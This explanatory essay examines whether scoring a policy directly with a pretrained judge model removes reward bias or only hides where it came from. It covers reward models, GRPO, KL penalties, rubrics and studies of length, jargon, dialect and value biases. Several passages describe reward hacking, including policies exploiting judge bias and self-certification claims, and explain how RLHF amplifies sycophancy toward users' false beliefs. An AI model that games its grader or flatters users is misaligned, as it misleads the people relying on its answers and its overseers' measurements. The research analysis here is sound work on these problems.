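# Does replacing a trained reward model with direct scoring by a pretrained model remove bias or hide its source?

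## Two ways to produce a reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scorer gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The scorer can be any procedure that supplies a reward. The model being trained is called the policy.

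For answers that no program can check, the usual scorer has been a trained reward model, which developers fit to records of which of two answers somebody preferred. In direct scoring, developers instead ask an existing language model to grade the answer and use the grade as the reward. This requires no preference labels or fitting, so it closes off one obvious way for raters' prejudices and careless habits to reach the policy. Whether it also removes the bias is much less clear, because the grading model may have picked up biases from its own training, which is usually less well documented.

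### Why open-ended answers need a scorer

A program can check the answers to some tasks. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against a set of tests, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how either check yields a yes-or-no reward. A summary, a poem or a piece of advice has no known correct answer to compare against. Developers could ask people to write good examples and train the model to copy them, but Murphy points out that such examples are hard to collect in quantity, and that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning can use these easier judgments because it needs only a score for something the policy has already written.

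Even when a task has a check, the check often covers only part of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) that a coding agent should produce code other people can maintain, which no test suite measures.

People also can't grade the answers as they arrive. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports drawing 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step of this kind of training, so 2,048 answers must be graded before the next step can begin. A single attempt by an agent can also run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. So a machine has to do the scoring, and it needs a source for its standards.

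### What the policy does with a score

An update rule uses the scorer's grades to change the policy. A common one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often about eight, and the scorer grades each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each grade and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best answer gets a weight of +1.4 in the update, the worst gets −1.4, and the middle two get 0.

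Subtracting the mean score removes any bias that raises every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so only a bias that favours some answers over others remains. Dividing by the standard deviation can then make a small bias large. Suppose four equally good answers earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, with the higher scores going to the two longer answers. After the division, the longer answers receive +1 and the shorter ones −1, just as they would if the scorer had rated them far apart. Murphy describes variants that omit the division because it can destabilise training on very easy and very hard prompts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026), a study from the data company Surge AI, uses such a variant.

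Many training objectives also contain a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible text.) In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave the penalty a weight of 0.05 and the reward 0.95. They explain that the penalty helps prevent reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards text that the scorer rates highly but that is poor or unnatural.

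Some recent projects, including Mehta and Chen's, train without the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and saw no better performance with it. In such runs no term in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a flaw in the scorer can shift the policy further.

### Human labels and a trained reward model

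All of this stays the same whichever scorer is used, but scorers differ in how they produce a score. The oldest of the three pipelines, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people.

A model, often the one that will become the policy, writes two answers to each of many prompts. A human rater marks the better answer in each pair, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. The data set of summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues reused from OpenAI contains about 92,000 of these labels.

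Developers then take a pretrained language model and put a small scoring layer on top of its last layer, so that for any prompt and answer it puts out a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the rater's choice. Training adjusts the scoring layer, and usually the model beneath it, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all labels of

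loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually raises B's score above A's.

The formula fixes only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The labels also don't record why a rater chose an answer. If one rater picked an answer because it was right and another picked one because it was long and sounded confident, the two records look the same, and the fitting step can raise r for whatever the chosen answers have in common.

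Once the reward model fits the raters' judgments well enough, the raters' work is done, and developers usually freeze the model and use it to score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

### A model's labels and a trained reward model

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so the second pipeline uses labels from a language model instead. Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that this made labelling more than ten times cheaper. They gave PaLM 2, a family of language models, a four-part prompt: an introduction with instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They then recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token.

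The order of the two candidates affected the result. When the researchers swapped the candidates, the smallest PaLM 2 model favoured the same position in 56 per cent of pairs, and the largest in 18 per cent. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

The label is softer than a human one. It might be 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, where a person would have picked one answer. The reward model trains on it with nearly the same loss it would use for human labels. The Bradley-Terry model turns the reward model's scores for the two answers into a probability that the first is better, and training moves that probability towards 0.6. Everything after that is the same as with human labels.

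Lee and colleagues note that this can be viewed as distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The reward then depends on two pretrained models. In their main experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model produced the labels and the smallest was trained on them to become the reward model, so bias could come from either model or from that training.

### Direct scoring

A reward model trained on the untrained policy's answers may become less accurate as the policy changes, because it has to score outputs unlike any in its label set. Lee and colleagues proposed direct scoring partly for this reason. The model that would have provided the labels instead scores the policy's latest outputs at every step.

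For summaries, their prompt casts the model as an expert rater and asks for a score from 1, "awful", to 10, a perfect summary. The original post follows, then the summary, then the word "SCORE:". The researchers do not simply take the grade that comes out. They compute the probability of each of the ten possible grades, scale the ten probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the weighted average:

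s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The last step rescales s, which runs from 1 to 10, to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is 2(s − 1)/9 − 1.

Suppose the model puts probability 0.5 on grade 7, 0.3 on grade 8 and 0.2 on grade 9. The weighted average is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7, which rescales to a reward of about 0.49. If the researchers had used only the most likely grade, the answer would have counted as a 7, which rescales to 0.33. A slightly better answer, with 0.5 on grade 7, 0.2 on grade 8 and 0.3 on grade 9, would have received the same reward, although its weighted average is 7.8. Liu and colleagues also use a weighted average, on a scale from 0 to 9, to get a finer-grained reward. Because GRPO works on differences within a group, the policy often learns from these fractions of a grade, which come from the model's probabilities and would not appear in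 any grade a person could read in the output.

### What drops out and what stays

Unlike the other two pipelines, direct scoring has no label set and no fitting step. This removes any bias that came only from those two sources, such as a rater's preference for long answers, a tired rater's mistakes in a batch of labels, or a shortcut that the scoring layer learned from the data.

Direct scoring removes the trained reward model but still relies on a pretrained model. Developers build a reward model by adding a scoring layer to a pretrained model, whereas in direct scoring the pretrained model produces the score itself. The prompt that Lee and colleagues use to score summaries asks about "quality" but defines only the ends of the scale, as awful and perfect, so the meaning of the word has to come from the model. They compared the two methods on summaries, using the smallest PaLM 2 model for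 the judgements in both, and human annotators preferred the direct version. In their experiment on helpful dialogue, the scorer and the starting policy were the same model. They warn in their impact statement that biases may pass from an off-the-shelf model to the policy, and that training may amplify them.

The "off-the-shelf" PaLM 2 models in that study had gone through instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and responses, but not reinforcement learning. Most judges today (language models prompted to grade answers), however, are finished assistants, and most of those have had post-training on human preferences. Liu and colleagues still call reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback the predominant method wherever nobody can check the output directly.

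The human labels therefore enter earlier, when the judge is trained. Whoever collected them probably did so for another purpose and under instructions that the current developer has never read. A developer who says that a directly scored policy learned from no human preference data is right about that training run, but most likely wrong if the judge's training is counted.

### Fine-tuned judges, generative reward models and rubrics

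Few large projects use either method in its pure form. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models to act as judges, using about 164,000 examples that a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had graded from 0 to 9. Such a judge writes out a grade, as a prompted judge does, but it was trained on labeled examples, like a trained reward model.

A closely related method, the generative reward model, writes out its reasoning about an answer before giving a score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the NVIDIA team used reinforcement learning to turn a large Qwen3 model into one. The model compared two answers, scored each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranked the pair from 1 to 6. It lost reward for each point of difference between its scores and ranking and the recorded ones, which came from two human preference datasets and a synthetic safety dataset. For questions about long documents, the team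 used a related Qwen3 model as a judge with no further training, so the same policy learned from both methods. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a later NVIDIA model, reports a generative reward model built from the same Qwen3 model with the same training framework. Any biases in that Qwen3 model could therefore have reached at least two families of policies.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dispensed with conventional scalar reward models, which output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and its judging and answering are trained together. This is about as far from the classic pipeline as a developer can get, but it still used "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

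Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, change what the scorer assesses. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form of the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The list may be specific to one prompt or a fixed set of principles for all prompts, as in constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. A scorer, commonly a judge, still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, accordingly treat rubric methods as a special case of using a language model as the reward model.

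How much a rubric restrains the judge depends on details such as the weights. In two of Mehta and Chen's five training runs, the reward is (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. On a rubric with ten criteria, meeting nine gives 0.6 and meeting all ten gives 1. The last criterion is worth 0.4 and each of the others about 0.07, so wrongly marking one criterion as unmet lowers the reward six times as much for an otherwise perfect answer as for one that already misses another criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five judges in rubric-based training on medicine and science and reports that changing the judge alone substantially changes the quality of the resulting policy, so written criteria evidently still leave a lot to the judge's discretion.

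The 2026 reports all suggest that the use of language models as graders in training has spread, though nobody seems to have counted how many models are trained this way. Mehta and Chen describe reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. In four of their five runs, the reward came from GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model with no extra training as a judge. *Judging the Judges* calls rubric rewards increasingly common, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including those from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, as a sign that rubric-guided and generative rewards matter in large-scale training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who work on alignment at Google DeepMind, expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training future ones. This trend includes graders trained for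 the purpose as well as those that weren't, so pure direct scoring is only one part of it.

### Two senses of bias

People who worry about biased rewards may have quite different things in mind. One is a tilt towards features that have nothing to do with quality, such as length, flattery or the position of an answer in the prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this as a sum:

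judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Its examples of bias are verbosity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-certification (claiming that the answer has met the requirements). Mehta and Chen evidently had self-certification in mind when they instructed their judge not to count a response's own claims as evidence. Unlike noise, the bias term does not average out over many answers. On this account, reward hacking is training in which the policy's gains accumulate in the bias term instead of the true reward.

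The other sense of bias concerns values. A scorer may consistently rank a cautious answer above a frank one, or one side's framing of a political dispute above the other's. The sum is less help here, because nobody can write down the "true reward" without first deciding whose values it should contain. If raters disagree about how blunt medical advice should be, more accurate measurement would not settle the disagreement. The developer may even want a bias of this kind.

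This difference affects the possible remedies. For length or flattery, developers can in principle build a gold score, a more trusted measure of quality kept out of training, and check where the scorer departs from it. For values, they can at best find out which way the scorer leans and decide whether to accept it. To make that decision, they need to know that the lean exists and preferably where it came from.

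### Three ways a bias can stay hidden

There may be no record of where a bias came from. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* report names the data used to train its generative reward model, HelpSteer3 and part of a public collection of 140,000 human preferences. Anyone who suspects that those raters shared a particular taste can inspect the data, though they can't do the same for the Qwen3 model underneath. A developer who buys access to GPT-6.1 Sol gets no such list. The scoring model itself can also change. Lee and colleagues caution that they could not guarantee exact reproduction of their results because the PaLM 2 models on Google's public service were subject to change.

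A bias may also leave no trace in a judge's prompt or stated reasons. Unlike a scalar reward model, which gives no reasons, a judge has a prompt that anyone can read and often writes a rationale. But the prompt for rating summaries doesn't mention length or tone, and it would be the same if the judge preferred long summaries. A rationale can also cite accuracy and coverage when something else influenced the grade.

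A bias may also escape the tests that developers run before training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models learned either to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy trained on its verdicts then refused 98 per cent of new questions of that type. Neither its overall accuracy nor its overall abstention rate revealed the loss, because twelve questions hardly change an average. Comparing the judge with an answer key on that one category would have exposed the fault at once, but developers would have needed a reason to check it.

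## What human labels and the fitting step add

Direct scoring can remove at most what the preference labels and the fitting step contribute. Part of that contribution is people's real taste. If most raters like lists, a reward model that scores lists highly is working as intended. Part depends on who the raters were and what instructions they had. The fitting step can add more by turning a weak pattern in the labels into a strong rule. A developer who knows only that a reward model scores lists highly can't tell which of these is responsible.

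### Changing one feature at a time

The labels alone can't settle the matter, because they don't record why a rater chose an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) worked around this problem with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature. The features were length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call an answer vague if it mentions many points in general terms but explains none of them.

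To make a pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else. Rewriting can accidentally alter other things, so comparing the rewrite with the original would be misleading. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the long version to make it short again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. Each sycophancy question contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were mostly about language-processing research. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided. Paid workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves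 because it needed expertise, so those votes are a little less independent than the others.

Four reward models then scored the same pairs. They were built on different base models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families, but all were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Three prompted evaluators, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the two answers in each pair and either chose the better one or declared a tie. Choosing between two answers is closer to AI labelling than to direct scoring. The researchers computed skew and miscalibration for each model. Skew is the share of pairs where the model chose the version with the added feature, and miscalibration is the share where its choice differed from the human majority's.

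### Where the reward models departed from people

The reward models chose the version structured with lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the version with jargon in 47.5 per cent, compared with 33.7 and 20.9 per cent for people. They also chose the vague version in about 61 per cent of pairs. On both vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent across all five features.

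Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer had a list-like structure, raters preferred it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent in the controlled pairs. The difference is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real knowledge, and raters rewarded the knowledge. A reward model fitted to those labels can learn to reward the terms even when the knowledge is missing.

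On the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. So on average, the features made a reward model more likely to choose an answer, though people mildly disliked them. The researchers conclude that reward models can exaggerate slight patterns in their training labels.

That seems right for jargon, but the experiment doesn't show that the fitting step caused the whole gap. Different people voted on the controlled pairs and produced the Skywork labels, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of raters. Skywork also combines several data sets, including OffsetBias, which was built to train evaluators to avoid known biases. It is therefore hardly a clean sample of any group's preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human. Some of the gap may also come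 from preferences the base models already had.

### The prompted evaluators did worse on flattery

On sycophancy, the prompted evaluators, which skipped both human labels and fitting, were further from the human votes than the reward models were. They should have been closer if labels and fitting were the main source of these biases. The evaluators chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for people, while the reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did. The evaluators also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

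This result counts against the view that direct scoring removes bias, but doesn't refute it. All three evaluators had already been trained as assistants, so the flattery may come from human labels used in that training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports a similar effect for length, where two small models' preference for longer stories grew during post-training. Still, replacing these particular reward models with these evaluators would have made the reward more sycophantic.

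### Repairing a trained reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs to repair the reward models. They searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to write the feature into the rejected answer. They kept the original label, so the pair became an example of, say, a vague answer losing. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, and for the structure and jargon features they mixed in some ordinary conversations.

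Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. On structure and sycophancy it rose by about four or five points, also within the margin of error. The reward models had started at or below the human rate on those two features, so examples that penalised them moved the models further from that rate.

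The method therefore needs someone to name the bias beforehand and check that it is one. It also depends on how GPT-4o interprets "vague" and "flattering" when applied to an answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a repair that finds a direction in the reward model's activations that tracks a bias, then removes that direction. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position. It did much less for failures that did not correspond to any single direction. Both repairs require access to the reward model's weights, which a developer has for a model it trained but not for a judge it rents from another company.

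### How a mild preference becomes a habit

A 65.5 per cent win rate for structured answers sounds harmless. Reinforcement learning can make much more of it, and the size of the effect follows from the training objective. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the KL weight, the price of moving away from it. The probabilities π(y) of all possible answers y must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. The expression to maximise is then

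Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − λ[Σ π(y) − 1]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every answer, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers:

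π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

Suppose two responses are equally good, but only one is a list. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that reproduces a 65.5 per cent win rate for the list must score it higher by ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. With a KL weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600. A policy that wrote lists 10 per cent of the time before training had odds of 1 to 9. Its new odds are about 67 to 1, so it writes lists more than 98 per cent of the time, even though the list lost in over a third of the labelled pairs.

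Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result in a slightly different form. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. With an even starting policy, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent to 0.0001 per cent when β is 0.1, and stays at 80 to 20 when β is 1.

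The calculation assumes a good deal:

- The 65.5 per cent reflects structure alone. In real pairs the structured answer may have been better in other ways, and the bonus for structure itself would then be smaller.
- The reward model has learned exactly this bonus and applies it to every prompt. On the controlled pairs the reward models chose structure far more often than 65.5 per cent of the time, so the real bonus could also be larger.
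- Training reaches the optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and a policy with limited capacity may not be able to get there.
- The reward keeps its original scale. Many training set-ups rescale it, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation, and the same β then means something different.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula and cautions that the optimum may not be more concentrated than human answers would be, depending on the reward, the starting policy and the human distribution. So 98 per cent is best read as a sign of how strong the pull can be. In runs with no KL penalty, the formula sets no limit, and the optimal policy always writes the highest-scoring answer.

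Two proposed remedies change the penalty but not the labels. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that developers can adjust separately, one that keeps the policy close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives a penalty under which the optimal policy matches the raters' preferences. Matching is not always desirable, because when raters disagree due to mistakes, giving extra weight to the majority filters out errors. Slocum and colleagues also found that quality suffered when they increased variety too much.

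The formula applies to any reward. On the 1-to-10 scale that Lee and colleagues used for direct scoring, one point is worth about 0.22 after rescaling. If a judge gives lists one extra point and β is 0.1, the odds of a list go up about ninefold, so a model that wrote lists 10 per cent of the time would write them about 50 per cent of the time. Direct scoring would remove the raters' 65.5 per cent, but the formula would still multiply the odds of whatever the judge favours.

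### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a harder case than lists, because raters may reward it on some questions and punish it on others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same optimal policy to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. If a strong penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones. If the policy moves further, the highest scores matter more, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to raise sycophancy even if most agreeing answers score badly. In both cases the policy must sometimes agree before training, since multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

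They then trace the difference in rewards back to the labels. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still receive a lower reward, because the Bradley-Terry model works with log-odds, which give lopsided comparisons more weight. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten and 1 per cent in the tenth. It wins 54 per cent of votes overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the fitted reward slightly favours correction. A minority of flagrant cases that nearly every rater rejects can therefore keep a reward model from learning a mild bias that is much more common.

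To see how often this protection fails, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, so human labels had tilted these reward models against sycophancy on most questions but towards it on a large minority. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

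Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or from models, which would avoid the annotators' biases. But the three evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose flattering answers, which suggests that such feedback is far from guaranteed to reduce bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and one option they list is a language model acting as judge.

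They also suggest that it matters who rates the answers to a question. People may choose an answer because it matches their own belief, and the person most likely to believe a mistake in a question is the one who wrote it. Reward models should therefore become more sycophantic if users rate the answers to their own prompts than if strangers do. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this conjecture, but many preference labels do come from users rating answers to their own questions.

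### Which people, and with what instructions

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one such source, a French government service where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. By February 2026 the service had collected more than 250,000 votes. The voters are unpaid volunteers who need no account, and about 89 per cent of the data is in French. Schools and universities use the service widely, which may be why science, technology and education make up almost a third of the topics. Bharadwaj and colleagues' paid workers, by contrast, judged answers to other people's questions in English and had to explain each choice in writing. A reward model fitted to either set of votes would learn "human preferences", but from quite different people doing different tasks. The French service also records little about its voters,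 which makes it hard to work out later whose taste the votes reflect.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters gave the same answer different ratings in 85 per cent of cases. Men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

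The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on different groups' ratings, with equal amounts of data from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the differences come from the labels rather than from a reward model exaggerating them. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, with 85 per cent agreement with human experts, so the results also reflect that model's biases. People within each group agreed with one another only weakly, so no group has a single view that a model could learn.

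How the ratings were handled mattered more than which group gave them. Keeping every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained model, while replacing each answer's ratings with the majority view lowered it by 16. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 4, though part of that shortfall may be due to a lack of data, since full agreement was rare. A five-point scale also worked better than a yes-or-no question. Developers usually make these decisions, which shape the labels before any reward model is trained on them.

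Some effects on particular groups appear only when somebody tests for them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software rules to translate 1,843 test items from mainstream American English into African American Language, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave away the PIN higher when the exchange was in African American Language.

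All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream versions of answers higher than the translated ones, by a moderate to large margin. On texts that people had written, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference, though many of these differences were small. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, an unusual input for a reward model, while the rule-based translations may have sounded unnatural. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower, and even the evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from the translated items. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference data and think this may explain part of the problem. They also point out that racial bias can come from pretraining.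 Direct scoring would not reduce bias from that source.

### Experts' taste in fiction

The most extreme mismatch between reward models and people is in creative writing. *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compares several ways of judging text in 95 settings. On creative writing that experts had assessed, reward models picked the experts' choice only 11 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scores that far below chance mean the reward models distinguished the texts very well but ranked them almost exactly backwards, and they did so on all 14 qualities the experts rated.

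The benchmark also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes on Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts 96 per cent of the time. A probe is fitted to labelled examples, which gives it an advantage over a reward model trained for something else. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained model can contain the information needed to predict expert taste while a reward model's scores favour the opposite choices. *JudgeBreak* presents this as a sign that training on human feedback can work against expert judgement.

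The fitting step may not be the cause, because experts and ordinary raters may want different things from a story. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten experts assessed 48 stories, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models. According to *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), that study found the human stories three to ten times more creative. *Measuring Psychological Depth*, which used shorter stories and included raters without expertise, came to a notably different conclusion about the models' abilities. If reward models learn from people who enjoy polished, conventional prose, and experts mark such prose down, the reward models may accurately reflect their raters' taste. The failures on the 14 qualities may also share one cause. If the comparisons mostly set professional fiction against machine-written fiction, a preference for the machine's style would lower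 all the scores.

Direct scoring does not obviously solve this problem. A prompted GPT-5.4 judge also did worse than the probes on the hardest creative tasks in *JudgeBreak*, even after the researchers had optimised its prompt. Labels from suitable raters can help a great deal. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on human choices between stories agreed with human preferences 78 per cent of the time, more often than any off-the-shelf judge in the comparison.

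## What a trained reward model inherits from its base model

Reward model training starts from a language model that already has its own way of representing words, topics and opinions. The labels constrain only the differences between the scores of answers that raters compared. If no comparison depends on whether freedom matters more than love, many scoring functions can fit the labels equally well but rank the two differently. The function that training produces therefore depends partly on the base model.

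### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, made such differences visible by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000. This exhaustive token search involves no sampling, so the top-ranked token is the highest-scoring one-token answer. The method is impractical for much longer answers, because the Llama vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

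One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The evidence for the base model's influence was weaker across all ten models. How closely two models' rankings agreed depended mostly on how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard, and taking the base model into account improved the prediction only slightly.

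The reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones, although a word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer. In some models, this held even after accounting for how positive the words were. The researchers suspect that the reward models inherited their base models' tendency to predict common words.

### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychology's distinction between agency and communion to measure the difference between "freedom" and "love" properly. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each.

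The researchers took ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. Scoring every token for every version would have taken too much computation, so in this test the models scored only nouns from the word lists. The researchers then compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words.

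When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The two groups differed by about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is important because a reward model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would have ranked them highly for both questions.

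A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst than the other group did, as a difference in values would predict. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked them higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. Those differences may reflect the words themselves more than the values they stand for.

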